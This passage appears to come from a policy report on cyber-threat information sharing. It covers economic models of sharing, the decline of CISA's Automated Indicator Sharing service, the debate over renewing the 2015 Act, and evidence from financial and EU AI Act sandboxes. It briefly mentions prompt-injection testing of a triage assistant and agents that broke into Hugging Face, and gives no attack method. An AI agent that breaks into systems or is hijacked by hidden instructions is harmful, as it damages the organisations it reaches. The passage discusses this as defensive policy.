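Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, two rivals selling similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing more increases a firm's risk of damaging leaks, but customers buy more when they believe the industry's products are secure. When one firm shares or invests more, the other has a reason to do so too. The benefits are larger for big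 firms and in highly competitive markets. Part of the gain comes from weaker price competition, so customers may pay for some of it.

The cost of leaks in this model has a factual basis. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in January 2003 a British security company broke off relations with CERT, the American coordination centre, and accused it of passing the company's vulnerability reports to third parties. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

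Both papers conclude that companies need extra incentives to share as much as would be best for society, but they disagree about how companies behave without those incentives. Neither tests its model on data. The disagreement matters for policy because, if Gal-Or and Ghose are right, legal protection could start a cycle in which one company's sharing encourages others to share. In the model of Gordon and colleagues, companies don't share even though sharing carries no legal risk.

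### Ten years of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service is the longest test of government sharing under the 2015 Act. The service is free and voluntary, and participants' computers send and receive indicators of compromise automatically. The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. "Other participants" include companies, state governments, ISACs and foreign partners. The last column also counts defensive measures.

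| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. One company accounts for most of the apparent recovery in the volume of indicators. The company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024, supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The annual total adds these collections together, so it probably counts most of the company's indicators twice. Without the company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

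The collapse in 2022 also happened mainly because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general blamed a lack of outreach for the service's decline. Poor outreach could explain why few organisations joined, but it explains less convincingly why half of the participants left in 2021.

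The auditors also examined whether the indicators were useful. They had already found the quality inadequate in 2017 and 2018. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) covered the next two years, drawing on interviews with three federal agencies and five other participants. It found that most indicators came with too little context to act on. An address might arrive with nothing to show why it was suspicious or whether attackers still used it. Some indicators pointed to harmless addresses, so participants' security tools raised false alarms. CISA also could not prove how many indicators it had shared.

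CISA upgraded AIS in March 2022, adding fields for context and a score that indicates whether other sources support an indicator. The later audit is more favourable, since the participants it interviewed found the service useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors contacted replied, none of them federal agencies, and satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. CISA officials also told the auditors that organisations had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their industry than dealing with the number of indicators.

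AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says the programme was earlier criticised for missing information about its funding. The audits do not estimate how many attacks AIS has prevented, so they do not show whether it is worth the money. CISA closed its separate services for classified indicators in December 2023 because it judged that they took more technology and staff than their presumed successes justified.

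### The argument over the 2015 Act

In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, used the AIS figures to argue against renewing the 2015 Act. It also opposed the federal clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. In its view, companies exaggerate the legal risks of sharing, since US antitrust authorities have long accepted companies exchanging technical security information. It would prefer AI developers to give their models directly to network defenders, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing.

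The criticism of AIS is convincing. The 2015 Act protected participants throughout the decline, so legal protection was not enough to keep them. But the Act also protects companies that warn each other privately, and the AIS figures do not measure how often they do so.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines the findings of inspectors general at seven agencies, who concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Besides AIS, they described FBI alerts, a Treasury feed for financial firms that opened in May 2024, and an energy programme that collects indicators from devices at the edge of companies' networks. In July 2025, GAO also found that the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing. It noted that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share before the Act.

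These reviews mainly checked whether agencies had followed the Act. For the Department of Homeland Security, the auditors used a sample of 17 unclassified indicators for each year to judge whether sharing was timely and adequate. The reviews are good evidence that agencies share information through several working channels, but they don't show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

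Companies expect the legal protections to matter. According to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend them. These groups have an interest in protection from lawsuits, but their members also decide whether to share, so a warning that they would share less deserves some weight.

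The Act's six-week lapse in the autumn of 2025 offers a better test. If companies sent much less information during those weeks than before and after, the Act probably makes a difference. The audits' annual figures stop in 2024, but CISA and the ISACs should have records that cover the lapse.

### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

Financial sandboxes have existed for about a decade, but Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that there is little empirical research on their effects. The best-known study, by Cornelli and colleagues, examined the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. Firms entered in batches at different dates, so the study could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital after joining, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more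 likely to survive and to obtain patents. Goo and Heo (2020) also linked the introduction of sandboxes to higher investment in financial technology.

The regulator's own figures are harder to interpret. In a 2017 review, the Financial Conduct Authority reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first batch were moving towards a wider launch. But it had accepted only 50 of the 146 applications for the first two batches and had looked for promising ideas, so many of these firms might have succeeded without its help. The staggered entry dates in the study by Cornelli and colleagues reduce this problem, though a firm may still join just when it is ready to attract investors.

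Policymakers around the world gave the World Bank mixed reports on whether sandboxes had increased competition, according to Ahern. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time to help a few firms. An advice service can answer questions from far more small companies, often sooner.

None of these results measures how much anyone learned about security. Investors may fund a company because a regulator admitted it to a sandbox, without knowing whether the tests found any flaws. Survival is no better a measure, because a company can stay in business after a breach if the harm falls on its customers. A sandbox that found a serious flaw in every product might delay launches and discourage investors, so it would look like a failure by the usual measures even if it had kept thousands of patients' records safe.

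To measure security learning, a competent authority could record how many vulnerabilities the project found that the developer's own tests had missed, how long the developer took to fix them, and how soon other affected companies heard about them. It would also need a comparison group, such as similar hospital assistants that had never been in a sandbox. The same testers could check how many of those still had the triage assistant's original flaw.

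### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern identifies three problems that could prevent the EU's AI sandboxes from working well. She bases her analysis on the AI Act, research on financial sandboxes and the plans Member States had made public by June 2025. Her conclusions are therefore reasoned predictions, not an evaluation of sandboxes in operation.

The first problem is capacity. National authorities have to encourage innovation, explain the AI Act, supervise companies and enforce the rules at once. Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in 19 Member States in 2024, and suggests that a lack of expertise, staff or money may have deterred the other eight. The Act doesn't let those countries opt out of AI sandboxes. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and scarce resources could outweigh the benefits of a sandbox. Security tests are especially vulnerable to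 a shortage of specialists. An authority with one overworked expert can check that the triage developer has a security policy, but may not have time to test the product with hidden instructions.

Coordination is difficult because each country applies the same law through its own authority. If the authorities interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most lenient country, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". For example, if one authority never asked for prompt injection tests, the triage developer could go there and get a clean exit report, which authorities in other countries would have to take into account favourably. Countries that want to attract AI companies would have little reason to make their own tests stricter.

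Arbitrage was still hypothetical when Ahern wrote, because only Spain had a working sandbox. The common templates in the Commission's November 2026 rules reduce the opportunity for it. Some developers may prefer a demanding authority if hospitals trust its reports more. Ahern wants the EU to lead the coordination of the national sandboxes, but she does not propose replacing them with a central one.

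Even a well-run sandbox may fail to attract companies, since taking part is voluntary. Ahern lists three reasons for them to stay away: they may worry about confidentiality, the AI Act does not relax its rules for participants, and completing a sandbox project does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. A company can instead follow the harmonised technical standards, which do create that presumption once the EU has approved them. For a product such as the hiring program, it can then do the assessment itself.

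This last problem could distort what authorities learn about security. A company that suspects its product has serious flaws has the most to lose from letting an official watch the tests. The protection from fines is meant to reassure such companies, but it does not cover lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Spain's 12 systems show that some developers will volunteer, but not what those who stayed away might have disclosed.

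### Reporting or repair as the bottleneck

For flaws that AI finds in other companies' software, slow repair now appears to be a bigger obstacle than slow sharing. According to figures Katie Moussouris cited when she criticised Gold Eagle, software makers had patched only about 6% of the valid flaws that Anthropic reported. The makers already had these reports, so faster sharing would not have helped with the rest.

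The figure is a snapshot, and makers may have received many of the reports only a few weeks earlier. It also combines urgent flaws with ones that can wait. A better measure would follow all the flaws reported in one month and record, by severity, how many the makers had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days.

A backlog can build up quickly when reports arrive faster than volunteers can repair flaws. If volunteers who can repair ten flaws a week start to receive 80 valid reports a week from AI developers, then after 13 weeks, roughly the usual disclosure period, they will have received 1,040 reports and repaired 130 flaws. A faster reporting system would not increase the number of repairs. If finders keep to their 90-day deadlines, they will soon be publishing flaws that nobody has repaired.

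AI can also help fix software flaws. At the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and produced working patches for 43 of them. Today's models are much more capable. But maintainers still have to check that a patch doesn't break something else, and users often take months to install it.

The Internet Governance Project credits Project Glasswing with letting defenders find and patch thousands of flaws before attackers could use them. This is plausible for a large company that searches its own code and has engineers ready to fix it. The 6% figure covers flaws that Anthropic reported to other people, some of whom may have had no engineers available to fix them. Giving models to defenders and helping maintainers therefore solve different parts of the problem.

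When AI systems are attacked or misused, defenders more often lack information. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, and developers seem to rarely warn their competitors, who can't fix weaknesses they haven't heard about.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

The history of AIS shows the risk of relying on a few contributors. An AI-ISAC would face the same risk because a handful of companies build the most capable models, and it could lose much of its information if one of them left. As with AIS, participants would also need context for the information they receive. A developer can do little with a malicious prompt that lacks a model version and success rate, just as a hospital can do little with an unexplained IP address.

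The AIS volumes are a poor guide to how much AI developers should share. One report of a new way to hijack AI agents may be more useful than a million addresses that attackers will abandon within days. A scheme for AI developers should count how many recipients tested their own products and how many changed something as a result.

Gordon and colleagues' model fits companies that test their own AI models for similar weaknesses, because each can save money by waiting for the others' results. It fits less well when a developer searches other people's software for flaws. The developer gets publicity for finding thousands of them, while the maintainers do most of the work of dealing with them. This will probably lead to too many reports, and giving the sender more legal protection would not fix that.

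The model also assumes that one firm's breach does not affect the other. If an AI developer has an incident, its customers could move to a rival, so the rival has a reason to withhold a warning. The incident could also persuade legislators to impose stricter rules on the whole industry, which is a reason to help, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Large AI developers with similar products resemble the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, and the information-sharing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum is consistent with the model. The model implies that small companies, such as the triage assistant's developer, gain less from exchanging information with rivals, so they depend more on warnings from a CSIRT or their model supplier.

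The funding results from British finance may only partly apply to AI sandboxes. Investors could take admission as a sign of quality, but participants get no exemption from the AI Act and no presumption of compliance at the end. Security agencies also face a measurement problem that the financial studies did not. Those studies could compare firms by the money they raised, but GAO reported in November that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. If two developers tell an agency how well their models break into industrial controllers, the agency may not be able to tell which model is more dangerous unless both developers ran the same test.
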